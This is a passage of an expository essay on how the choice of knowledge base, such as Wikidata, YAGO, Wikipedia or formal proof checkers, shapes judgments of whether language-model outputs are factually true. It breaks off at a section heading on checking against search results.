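# Choosing the knowledge base against which language-model outputs are judged as true

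## What it means to judge a statement against a knowledge base

To judge a statement against a knowledge base is to check whether it agrees with a body of statements that someone has accepted as the standard. People who evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do this constantly, because a model can write fluently about almost anything, whether or not what it writes is true. The knowledge base may be an encyclopedia, a set of web pages, a collection of court decisions or an answer key, which is a fixed list of questions and their accepted answers. It may also be a knowledge graph, which stores its content as short subject–property–value statements such as "Roku – headquarters – Los Gatos". Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, is a well-known example. The evaluator has to choose a knowledge base, and whether a model's sentence is judged true depends partly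 on that choice.

### Answers that a procedure can decide

Some statements can be judged without a knowledge base. If a model claims to have proved a theorem and writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, uses this test, under which a solution is correct if and only if the kernel accepts its proof and the proof uses no forbidden axioms, such as the placeholder that Lean users write where a proof is missing. A unit test similarly runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

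A truth oracle is a procedure that returns the correct verdict on any statement in its domain. These domains are narrow. A proof assistant's kernel checks whether a given proof establishes a given formal statement, but it can't judge a statement that comes without a proof. A test suite checks a program's behavior only on the inputs it includes.

No computation can settle whether "Roku has its headquarters in Los Gatos" is true, so an evaluator has to compare the sentence with a record. If the record is Wikidata's, the sentence may well pass even though it is wrong. An audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that Wikidata still listed Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. A model that answered "San Jose" would have failed. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes the more general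 point that factual truth lies outside the model and that an evaluator can certify only support, meaning that an answer stays within what some authorized evidence entails. A correct answer can therefore lack support, as "San Jose" does when judged against the Wikidata record, and a supported answer can be false, as "Los Gatos" is.

### What a formal check leaves open

Formal methods do not avoid the problem entirely. The kernel checks a formal statement, but people ask their questions in words. A person or a model has to translate the question, and the kernel cannot check the translation against the original. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) point out in *The Faithfulness Gap* that a formal statement can be well formed and provable and still encode a different theorem from the one the mathematician meant.

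*FaithformBench* (2026) sorts these failures into three kinds. Error induction turns valid mathematics into a false formal statement, silent correction turns an invalid step into a true one, and semantic drift covers any other mismatch in meaning. Silent correction is a particular problem for grading a model's reasoning, because the translation repairs the model's mistake and the kernel then certifies the repaired version.

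miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems stated both in words and in formal language, shows how much this matters in practice. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the two versions of more than half of the problems, and 16 formal statements that nobody could prove as written. The paper also tested pairs of models, in which one translates each problem and the other proves it. On the original test set, the strongest pair produced proofs that Lean accepted for 77.5% of problems. The figure fell to 49.2% when proofs of excessively simplified problems received no credit, as they would from an Olympiad judge, although Lean had made no mistake in either case. Automated checks of the translations did not help much. An automated judge passed 97.5% of one model's translations of the test set, while human reviewers passed 62.7%.

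The problem sometimes lies in the original question. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a verified proof of problem 124 in a public catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the catalogue, explained in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, that Erdős had asked two versions and that the system had solved the easier one. The original paper contains the harder one, and Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the easier one. The proof is correct on any of these readings, but it takes people who know the literature to determine which question it answers. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics, and they trace some such errors to an informal source that was vague or wrong.

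Even the definition of a faithful translation depends on acceptance. Mohammad and Sheikh imagine the range of formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing a sentence *N*. A candidate *F* is ε-faithful if, for a statement *I* drawn from that range, the probability that *F* and *I* are provably equivalent is at least 1 − ε. A community therefore judges the translation, and the oracle checks everything after it. A sentence on Roku has no later step for an oracle to check, so judging it depends entirely on acceptance.

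### From an answer to a score

Evaluators who use a knowledge base usually extract claims from the model's answer, find the part of the base relevant to each claim, compare the two, assign a label, and combine the labels into a score. Each step involves decisions that the published score does not show.

Suppose a model writes: "The Alder Bridge, a graceful span over the Welm, opened in 1931. Ines Marlow designed it, it cost two million crowns, and no worker died during construction." Checkers usually split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, so that one wrong detail does not count against the correct ones around it. This answer yields five, leaving out "graceful" because no record could confirm it. The extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude opinions, unattributed speculation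 and instructions, and require each remaining claim to make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. They also treat "X claims that Y" as a fact about what X said, even if Y is speculative, so a model can pass the check by attributing a doubtful statement to someone who did make it.

Methods differ in how much they extract from a text. FActScore, a metric from 2023, breaks a text into single pieces of information, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that its extraction method suits biographies and does not carry over to other subjects. A later metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could verify. This filter is useful because, as *DecMetrics* (2025) explains, an evaluator who assumes every claim is verifiable will also extract examples and hypotheticals and may unfairly penalize the model for them. Other evaluators reject extraction altogether.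 *DeepFact* (2026), which concerns long research reports written by models, keeps whole sentences and labels a sentence "inconclusive" or "contradictory" if any part of it deserves that label. Under this rule, the whole second sentence about the bridge would fail.

The next step is to search the knowledge base, either by matching the bridge and the property in a knowledge graph or by retrieving passages from a text collection. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, instructs its judge to use only the context supplied. If the search misses the right passage, the judge will report that information is lacking, just as it would if the knowledge base had never contained that passage. The judge in this study is a language model, as is often the case, which adds another source of error.

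A knowledge base can support a claim, contradict it, or leave it unsettled. *EvoTrustRAG* defines these relations with unusual precision. The context supports a claim only if it entails the claim with the same entity, relation, value, polarity (whether the claim affirms or denies) and time period. It contradicts the claim only if it contains evidence for an incompatible value or for the negation. Every other case is classed as "not enough information".

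A knowledge base that lists Tomas Rehn as the bridge's designer is incompatible with the claim about Ines Marlow only if a bridge can have just one designer. If two people can share the role, the base does not settle whether the claim is true. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for each property about whether it takes one value or several. The example here assumes one designer and a base with five statements about the bridge: it crosses the Welm, it opened in 1931, Tomas Rehn designed it, it is made of steel, and it is 210 meters long.

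| Claim in the answer | What the base holds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge crosses the Welm | Crosses: Welm | Supported |
| It opened in 1931 | Opening: 1931 | Supported |
| Ines Marlow designed it | Designer: Tomas Rehn | Contradicted |
| It cost two million crowns | Nothing | Unsettled |
| No worker died during construction | Nothing | Unsettled |

### What to do with claims the base does not settle

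The usual score is factual precision, the share of a response's atomic claims that the knowledge base supports. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the last two rows of the table.

Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the knowledge base is false. This is sensible when the base is complete by design, like a train timetable, where a train that is not listed does not run. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing is undecided. This suits an encyclopedia or Wikidata, since neither lists every fact. Yet many scores in effect apply the closed-world assumption, regardless of whether their designers believe the base is complete. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a verifier labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, but only the first label counts as support. Later stages therefore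 treat a claim that could not be checked the same as one that is wrong.

A second model also makes five claims about the same bridge. It gets the river, the year and the steel right, names Ines Marlow as the designer, and gives the length as 250 meters. The knowledge base supports the first three claims and contradicts the last two.

| Treatment of unsettled claims | First answer | Second answer |
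|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 2 of 5 = 40% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| Drop them | 2 of 3 = 67% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| Report them separately | 40% supported, 20% contradicted, 40% unsettled | 60% supported, 40% contradicted, 0% unsettled |

The ranking of the two models reverses between the first row and the second, although the answers, the base and the labels stay the same. With *s* supported, *c* contradicted and *u* unsettled claims, the score is *s*/(*s* + *c* + *u*) under the first rule and *s*/(*s* + *c*) under the second. If the records are right, the true share of correct claims lies anywhere from *s*/(*s* + *c* + *u*) to (*s* + *u*)/(*s* + *c* + *u*). That share is between 40% and 80% for the first answer and exactly 60% for the second. We therefore cannot determine from the base which model was more accurate, and only the third row shows this.

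Both single-number rules also reward odd behavior. If missing facts count as false, a model scores best by repeating what the base already contains and leaving out true details that its editors never recorded. If evaluators drop unsettled claims, a model can score 100% with one supported statement and nine invented ones that the base neither supports nor contradicts. Reporting unsettled claims separately seems to me clearly better than either rule, though it gives up the single figure that people like to use to rank models.

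Some evaluators score whole answers instead of claims. The error measure in *EvoTrustRAG* counts a response as a failure when at least one claim is contradicted or lacks enough information. Both bridge answers fail by this measure, and the first would fail even if the model corrected the designer's name.

### World, view, policy and truth function

The position paper *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, December 2025, revised June 2026) offers a notation for these choices. "Hallucination" is the field's word for fluent output that is false or lacks support, but researchers use it in several incompatible ways. The paper argues that each use tacitly fixes the same few components.

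The first is a reference world *W*, which encodes what counts as true. Formally it is a triple (*S*, *H*, *R*): a set *S* of possible states of the world, a set *H* of possible histories of interaction, such as instructions and dialogue, and rules *R* that say which combinations of state and history are admissible. *W* can be a source document, a database, a simulator or a program. A view function *V* picks out the portion of *W* that bears on an input *x*; in the paper's examples it amounts to what the model gets to see. A conflict policy *P* says which source prevails when sources disagree. Finally, a truth function *T* takes the input and an atomic claim *c* and returns one of three values:

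*T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}.

An output *y* hallucinates with respect to *W* and *P* if and only if at least one claim in *C*(*y*), the set of its atomic claims, has the value false. The three values mean that a claim is supported, contradicted or unsettled. An answer key is the special case in which *W* never changes and *T* only checks whether an answer belongs to a fixed set.

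Unknown claims do not count as hallucinations, so this is an open-world definition. Without the claim about Ines Marlow, the first bridge answer would contain no hallucinations, even though the knowledge base would not support half of the remaining claims. Liu and colleagues also require claim extraction to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", a condition many pipelines ignore. Their framework covers "X is 70% likely", because that statement could turn out wrong, but excludes hedges without a number.

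The case for the notation rests on an example about Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage in which Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might take the passage as *W* and call this reply a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage. A researcher who studies open-domain question answering, where no source document comes with the question, might take the actual world as *W* and call the reply correct. Each verdict follows from the choice of *W*, and the reply alone gives no reason to prefer either.

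One could describe the same dispute through *P*. Put the passage and general knowledge into a single *W* and the result is no longer consistent, meaning that its statements cannot all be true together; the policy then has to say whether the passage overrides the rest. (What an evaluator should do with an inconsistent base is a large question of its own.)

Another example in the paper shows that the notation does not remove the need for judgment. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model names a capital and adds that the country has two million inhabitants. The paper labels the claim about the capital false and the claim about the population unknown, because the population within the fiction is not recorded. But a fictional country has no real population either,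 so the paper seems to judge the first claim against the actual world and the second against the film. I doubt that this damages the framework, which asks people to state *W* so that others can notice such slips, but it shows how easily *W* shifts during an evaluation, even in a short example.

Liu and colleagues concede that no single complete reference world exists for open-domain questions. Someone has to construct *W*, usually from a bounded, task-specific and versioned source, such as a collection of clinical guidelines or a Wikipedia snapshot (a copy frozen at a stated date). An evaluation against such a source measures agreement with it, which they call referential consistency, and they explicitly give up the goal of judging absolute truth. They also allow that conflict policies may be subjective. So when *T* returns "true" for Roku and Los Gatos, the value means "true in this copy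 of Wikidata", and the test does not establish the claim without that qualification.

### Hallucination and factuality

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality from hallucination. Factuality is the correctness of an output with respect to established sources of verification, and it requires an oracle outside the model. ("Oracle" is used loosely here for whatever determines the ground truth. Few factual questions have an oracle in the stricter sense of a procedure that is always right.) Hallucination is inconsistency with what the model had access to. It is intrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the text the model was given, and extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data.

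In their first example, a user asks a model in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data end in September 2023, and it answers Tokyo in 2021. This is a factual error, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination, because the answer fits the training data. In their second example, a document in the prompt says the 2024 Games took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is true of the world, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

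The distinction matters in practice because a model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when it is unsure, but refusals add nothing to its factual knowledge. Fixing the Tokyo answer requires supplying newer information. The disagreement with Liu and colleagues is partly verbal, since "the training data" is one more possible *W*, but it does change labels. Their definition makes the Tokyo answer a hallucination when it is measured against present-day facts.

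Bang and colleagues argue that an oracle for factuality can be hard to define and even controversial, whereas hallucination can be judged against a reference internal to the model, its training data. I think this advantage is smaller than it looks. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so the benchmark draws its questions about known facts from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. In practice, this means comparing answers with a chosen knowledge base. Training data also contain contradictions. Bang and colleagues don't count an output as a hallucination if any part of the data supports it, even if it is controversial, so two models could contradict each other without either hallucinating. That may be a fair way to study whether a model invents things, but it doesn't tell a user which answer to believe.

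### Worlds in which every fact is known

Nobody has a complete *W* for the real world, but researchers can build a small world and test models there. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) takes this approach, with an overlapping team and the same notation. Its benchmark has three parts: grid-shaped rooms with doors, fires and floods (839 questions), chess positions (350 questions), and records of an AI agent at work on a Linux computer (529 questions). In the grid rooms, the simulator tracks where every object is, so a program can label each answer without a human annotator or a reference text. The researchers can also vary one component at a time. For example, they can hide part of a room, which changes *V*, or add a notice board that contradicts what the model has observed, with a stated policy that observation takes priority.

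This control yields findings that an encyclopedia-based test could hardly deliver. In the grid rooms the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, hallucinated on 5.0% of questions overall. The rate was 0.4% for questions about what was directly visible and 25.3% for questions about what an action would cause. The base cannot be blamed for that gap, since it contains no gaps, no stale entries and no disputed ones. (The Linux part is less pure. A language model wrote its questions from recorded changes to the file system, and the researchers then filtered them.)

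These rates do not cover the situation in the Roku example. The questions concern a world described in the prompt or, for chess, rules that are the same for everyone. They do not test whether a model has stored correct facts about companies, treaties or people, and a model that makes few errors about doors and fires may make many about head offices. A synthetic world also cannot show how often a real knowledge base is wrong, because its own knowledge base is correct by construction.

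## Wikidata as the standard of truth

Evaluators who ask language models about real people and places need a record that someone else keeps, whereas researchers who build a small artificial world already know every fact in it. Many evaluators choose Wikidata, which is free, covers more than 100 million things, and has statements in a regular form that a program can turn into questions.

### How Wikidata stores a claim

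Each thing in Wikidata has its own page, called an item, with a number that distinguishes it from other things of the same name. Editors describe the item through statements, which each pair a property with a value. They can add qualifiers that limit the claim, such as a start or end date, and references that give its source. Every statement is also ranked as preferred, normal or deprecated. To record Roku's move properly, an editor would keep Los Gatos with an end date of 2019, add San Jose with a start date, and rank San Jose as preferred.

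*Wikidata: A Free Collaborative Knowledgebase* (2014), by Denny Vrandečić and Markus Krötzsch, explains that Wikidata collects what sources claim and allows conflicting claims because people will not agree on every fact. An item can therefore give two founding years for the same museum, each with its own reference.

A test that needs one right answer has to choose between such values. The simplest kind of Wikidata query returns only the values with the best rank, so an evaluator who uses it adopts a policy for resolving conflicts, perhaps without noticing. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI used a different policy. When a museum had several founding dates, he took the one with the most references, and he dropped the question if this did not single out one date. This rule can favor outdated values, because a company that spent many years in one town may have more references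 for its old address than for its new one.

Editors can also record that no value exists. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alan Turing, whose item states that he had no spouse. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 with "Alan Turing married", its top prediction was "Sara Lavington". The no-spouse statement is enough to reject that answer, but Wikidata has no such statement for most things that never happened.

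### From a statement to a test question

Testing language models against stored facts became popular with LAMA, a test from 2019. Fabio Petroni and colleagues turned facts into sentences with a gap and counted how often BERT, an early language model, filled the gap with the recorded value. A program can grade the answer to "Alan Turing was born in ___" by comparing the model's word with the record. LAMA allowed only one correct answer per question, which works less well for children or awards than for birthplaces, because a person can have several children or awards.

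*SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to judge whole statements instead. It takes 500 triples of subject, property and object from a copy of Wikidata with data up to September 2024, and adds four false versions of each. Two replace the subject or the object with a random entity, and the other two use a substitute that resembles the original more closely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each of the 2,500 triples as a sentence in eight languages, and five models then judged the resulting 20,000 statements.

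The false statements are essential because a model can do well on true ones by accepting every statement. In Korean, a small LLaMA model from Meta accepted 88% of the true statements but rejected fewer than 30% of the false ones.

Wikidata rarely states what is false, though, so Park and colleagues have to infer it. They label an altered triple false if it does not appear in Wikidata and draw another substitute if it does. This check ensures only that Wikidata lacks the altered triples, although they describe it as a guarantee that the triples are false. The labels therefore rest on the closed-world assumption. This does little harm when the substitute is random, since few random pairings are true. The risk is greater when the substitute resembles the original. For example, if a person holds citizenship of two countries but Wikidata lists only the first, a triple altered to name the second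 will be labelled false, and a model that correctly judges it true will be marked wrong.

This problem probably doesn't undermine one of the paper's main findings. In 59 of 80 comparisons, models rejected the closer substitutes at least as often as the random ones, even though plausible falsehoods should be harder to spot. Accidentally true statements should be more common among the closer substitutes, where they would lower the scores of well-informed models, so better labels would, if anything, strengthen the result. The individual verdicts are less reliable, because the process is automatic and no expert reviews the 2,000 altered triples.

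*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with recorded facts and checks whether a model's answer states them. Its program picks an entity from a knowledge graph, selects three of its recorded facts at random, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that covers them. One prompt asks for the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A first filter rejects answers that seem to describe the wrong entity. The program then turns each recorded fact into a sentence and uses other models to decide whether the answer states it. Each correctly stated fact earns one point, and a misstated or omitted fact earns nothing. A model that declines to answer gets one point out of three, the same as a model that gets one fact right.

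Under this method, a model that names the recorded child and adds an invented one would still earn the point, because the fact check only searches for facts in the graph, but a model that names only a real child missing from the graph would earn nothing. The program also discards any entity with fewer than three usable facts, so the test is skewed toward entities that editors have documented well. The fact check agreed with human judges 87.74% of the time, so about one verdict in eight would differ from a person's even if the graph contained no mistakes.

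### An audit of 557 questions

The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives some indication of how often the records behind such questions are right. Li's benchmark estimates a model's size from the number of obscure facts it can recall. Of its 1,400 questions, 557 come from Wikidata, and Li compared these with Wikipedia and other web sources after a first round of results. He describes the 557 as belonging to the three hardest of seven tiers, although his table of the final set lists only 341 Wikidata questions there and spreads the others over the easier tiers.

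The audit led to 119 changes, which is 21% of 557 questions or 35% of 341. Li reworded 64 questions, replaced 51 and corrected the answers to four. The total of 119 and an appendix both support the figure of four, but one passage in the main text mentions five corrected questions. The appendix on the audit does not resolve the difference.

Ambiguous questions were the most common fault. Wikidata's answer was correct for one entity, but the question didn't make clear which entity it meant. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida, and dozens of paintings are titled "Madonna and Child". In other cases, Li's program extracted the wrong date. It gave 1905 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum, apparently because the building was constructed then, although Wikidata correctly listed 1947.

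Some of the errors were in Wikidata itself. Besides stale entries like Roku's, Li found that Wikidata dated Makran Medical College to 2015 and Wikipedia dated it to 2017, and he adopted Wikipedia's date. Wikidata also named Susse Frères, a bronze foundry, as the creator of *L'Homme qui marche I*, a sculpture by Alberto Giacometti. This entry is defensible if one reads "creator" loosely, since a foundry makes the bronze, but it becomes plainly wrong when a template turns it into a question about the sculptor. For several films, Wikidata also listed the author of the original story as the screenwriter.

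Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The Cinémathèque de Tanger, a Moroccan cinema, had three founders, so Li told the judge to accept any of them. Disputed territory was harder. Wikidata placed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, although China and the Philippines claim it too. It placed Cape Plaka in Ukraine, which matches the international recognition of Crimea as Ukrainian but not Russia's control of the peninsula since 2014. Li dropped the question about Loaita Cay. For other disputed places, his policy allowed him to keep Wikidata's answer and grade models against it.

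A model that answered "the Philippines" for Loaita Cay would have failed only because an editor had entered a different country's claim. Wikidata can hold all three claims with their sources, but the question "In what country is Loaita Cay?" allows only one answer. An evaluator could instead ask which states claim the island, since the claimants could agree on the answer to that question.

Li also looked for replacement questions in other parts of Wikidata and checked the candidates on the web. The results differed greatly between properties:

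| Property | Passed the web check | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% | None reported |
| Founding year | About 95% | Li's program extracted the wrong date |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Disputed territory |
| Film director | 67–100% | Several films share a title |
| Founder | 75% | Entry names an organization instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | About 70% | Entry names the foundry |
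| Creator of a painting | About 70% | Nearly all obscure titles are ambiguous |
| Screenwriter | 50% | Entry names the author of the story |
| Headquarters | 25% | Entry is out of date |

The pattern makes sense because rivers rarely change where they end, while companies move and nobody has to update Wikidata when they do. The exact figures are much less reliable. They rest on about 120 web checks in total, and the appendix bases its ranking on four rounds of searching that contain only 93, or about nine for each of the ten kinds of fact. If Li checked eight headquarters and two passed, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 65%.

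The way Li selected the candidates also makes Wikidata look worse than it is. He sorted questions into tiers with six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fifth tier if the fifth model answers it correctly and the fourth does not, and to the seventh if all six fail. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with Wikidata, so a question with a wrong recorded answer looks very hard, because even models that give the true answer are marked wrong. Most of the web checks concerned candidates for the seventh tier.

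This effect can be strong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records are wrong, and that the best models know the true fact in 90% of cases and never repeat a wrong record. They fail on 95 of the 950 accurate records, because they do not know the fact, and on all 50 wrong ones. Of these 145 "hardest" questions, 34% have a wrong recorded answer, although only 5% of all records are wrong. The 25% for headquarters therefore does not mean that three quarters of the headquarters in Wikidata are out of date. The result for river mouths is more reassuring than it first appears, since those entries passed despite this selection.

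The same effect explains why all the questions with corrected answers moved from the seventh tier to the fifth when Li ran them through the reference models again. They had seemed harder than they were because the models had been giving the right answers all along, but those answers were marked wrong for not matching the old record. If strong models consistently fail a question with the same answer, an evaluator can take that as a warning that the record may well be faulty.

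The audit did not catch everything. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) flagged 45 of the 557 questions, about 8%, because at least three Wikidata items shared the name in the question. They also found faults that a program could not easily detect. One question was about when Oxford was founded, but teaching there goes back to at least 1096 and the university received its royal charter in 1248. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days and posted them without any review, which may explain some of the inconsistent counts.

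In the revised paper, Li used a narrower test and flagged 29 Wikidata questions. When he removed these and 60 other doubtful questions, his size estimates for leading models changed by less than 5%. Bad questions can therefore have little effect on an average over 1,400 questions, which is what evaluators need to compare models. But each bad question still produces wrong verdicts, which is a problem for evaluators who want to know whether a particular answer is true.

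### Facts that Wikidata does not list

The audit covered values that Wikidata records, but missing values are a more frequent problem. The copy that Park and colleagues used contained about 112 million items, 12,120 properties and 788 million triples, or roughly seven triples per item. Most items therefore have no value for most of the properties that could apply to them. The researchers kept only triples that could stand alone as sentences and whose parts had names in all eight languages, which left 2.1 million, less than 0.3% of the total.

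Some facts do not fit the structure of a knowledge base. Razniewski and colleagues point out that the major knowledge bases had no property for whom a person worked with. GPT-3 correctly named Gordon Welchman as a colleague of Turing's, but an evaluator could not have looked this up as a triple.

Wikidata can also list a property but leave out some of its values. In 2021, for example, it listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun as a citizen of France but not of the United States. GPT-3 wrongly gave some weight to Canada. Under the closed-world assumption, "American" and "Canadian" would both count as false. Under the open-world assumption, neither would, so the evaluator could not penalize the model for Canada.

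The partial-completeness assumption is a compromise between these two. Luis Galárraga and colleagues introduced it in 2013 for AMIE, a program that searches incomplete knowledge bases for general rules, such as "married people usually live in the same place". It assumes that if the base lists at least one value of a property for some subject, it lists all of them. In symbols, let *K* be the base, *s* a subject and *p* a property:

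- If *K* contains (*s*, *p*, *o*) for at least one value *o*, then any triple (*s*, *p*, *o*′) that is missing from *K* counts as false.
- If *K* contains no value for *s* and *p*, then (*s*, *p*, *o*′) is undecided.

Suppose Wikidata lists one child, Jonas, for a writer named Clara Osten, and a model answers that she has two children, Jonas and Lena. All three assumptions count Jonas as supported. They differ on Lena, and the verdict also depends on what the item contains:

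| Children on Osten's item | Closed-world | Open-world | Partial completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | False | Undecided | False |
| Nothing | False | Undecided | Undecided |
| "No value" | False | False | False |

The middle row shows the advantage of partial completeness over the closed-world assumption. If nobody has entered anything about Osten's children, the model is not penalized for naming one. In the first row, however, if Lena exists but no editor added her, partial completeness gives the same wrong verdict as the closed-world assumption. A model that names both children then has a factual precision of 50%, while a model that names only Jonas gets 100%.

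The assumption is safe for properties that can have only one value, such as place of birth. It is much weaker for children, awards and citizenships, where editors may add the best-known value and stop. LeCun's item listed a citizenship, so an evaluator assuming partial completeness would also have rejected "American". Wikidata has a separate property for the number of children, which sometimes shows that the list of children is incomplete. If Osten's item gives that number as two but names only Jonas, the evaluator should leave the claim about Lena undecided.

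The assumption was also made for rule mining, which tolerates missing data better than grading does. A few children missing from the knowledge base only shift AMIE's estimate of how reliable a rule is, but each one can cause an evaluator to mark a true answer as an error. It therefore seems best to apply partial completeness only to properties where there is reason to think that editors finish their lists, and to keep the open-world assumption for the rest.

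### YAGO, a smaller graph with stricter rules

Some evaluators avoid Wikidata's disorder by using a cleaned version of it. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, first tried Wikidata and found entries that could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. For example, Wikidata listed one politician's party as "independent politician", which is not a party, and listed a fellowship, "Fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences", as an award a scientist had won. The researchers switched to YAGO, a subset of Wikidata whose statements have to satisfy formal constraints.

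The constraints limit which kinds of things can have a property, which kinds of values it can take, and how many. If the value of "member of political party" has to be a party, the entry for the independent politician violates the constraint and is removed. According to a 2020 paper on YAGO that El Hamdani and colleagues cite, the constraints remove about 28% of Wikidata's triples. The remaining statements are consistent with one another and with the constraints.

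The dataset contains 19,137 questions about 50 properties, built from YAGO. It covers only entities with a Wikipedia page and excludes dates and other literal values. Many questions have several correct answers, so each response is scored as a set. If *G* is the set of values the model gives and *T* is the set of values that are correct according to YAGO, precision is |*G* ∩ *T*| / |*G*|, recall is |*G* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean.

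In one of their examples, the question is which teams Lionel Messi has played for, and *T* contains Argentina's national team, FC Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami. A model that gives the three clubs and Spain's national team has a precision and a recall of 75%. A model that gave all four teams in *T* and added FC Barcelona B, the reserve side for which Messi played as a teenager, would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 80%, because this way of scoring treats every answer outside *T* as wrong, even a true one. Cleaning a knowledge base does not prevent this, because it does not add missing facts.

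YAGO also supplied the names that counted as correct. A model that gave "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch was marked wrong under exact matching, because the expected answer was "Tuckahoe marble". The researchers therefore restricted each answer to a list of all the values that the property takes in YAGO. This raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, from 32.3% to 46.0%. They conclude that ordinary tests underestimate models' knowledge. That is probably right in part, but the list also helps the model by excluding answers of the wrong kind and showing how specific the answer should be. It also prevents the model from naming anything that YAGO lacks.

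YAGO's stricter rules reduce coverage. For specialized subjects, El Hamdani and colleagues had to add KAMEL, an older set of questions drawn directly from Wikidata. Its 122 properties include some in music, sports and health that have too few entries to meet YAGO's requirements. On these questions, the same Llama model scored 8.7% without the list of names and 32.0% with it. But KAMEL lacks YAGO's protection against badly formed entries, so an evaluator who wants the wider range of subjects has to accept more of Wikidata's errors.

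Enforcing constraints can also delete true information. The entry for the independent politician was badly formed, but it recorded that she belonged to no party. Once it is removed, the knowledge base can't support a model's correct statement that she is an independent. The same can happen to any fact recorded in a form that the constraints' designers did not expect.

A consistent knowledge base can still contain false facts. "Roku – headquarters – Los Gatos" would satisfy constraints of this sort, because Roku is a company, Los Gatos is a town, and the entry gives a single value. If an editor added San Jose without any dates, a rule that allows one headquarters would reveal the conflict but not which town was right. El Hamdani and colleagues tried to exclude outdated facts by keeping only facts that also appear in Wikidata. This removes facts that Wikidata's editors have corrected since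 the YAGO version came out, but not old addresses they haven't noticed.

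## Wikipedia or the open web: how the choice changes factuality scores

Wikidata holds facts that fit into a single statement. A biography also covers things that don't fit, such as why someone left a job or how critics received a book, so evaluators usually check longer texts against other texts. Most use either Wikipedia or the open web. Pratuat Amatya and colleagues found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this choice changed a model's score more than any of five training methods meant to make the model more factual.

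### Checking a biography against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies, split each one into atomic claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the percentage of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports, averaged across its biographies. ChatGPT scored 58% when people did the checking. Having people check 6,500 biographies from 13 newer models would have cost $26,000, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves passages and a language model uses them to judge each claim. They reported an error rate below 2%.

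Under the *FActScore* instructions, annotators could use any Wikipedia page but no other source. They started from the page that seemed most relevant and could follow links or search for others. They could also combine sentences, for example to work out someone's age at death from two dates. If Wikipedia did not contain the information, they had to click "Not-supported" even if they knew the claim was true, which is in effect the closed-world assumption.

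Checking a biography against all of Wikipedia can let through facts about a different person with the same name. If the writer Clara Osten shares her name with a swimmer, a biography that credits the writer with the swimmer's medals could pass because the swimmer's article supports those claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) instructs annotators to identify the central figure of the biography and accept a fact only if that person's own article supports it.

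This rule also rejects true facts that appear only in other articles, but the loss seems small. Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, hired native speakers to grade biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali against a single Wikipedia page and against the whole Wikipedia in that language. Scores were about three points higher on average with the whole Wikipedia. The score for GPT-4's Spanish biographies rose from 82.9% to 86.8%.

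### Checking it against search results

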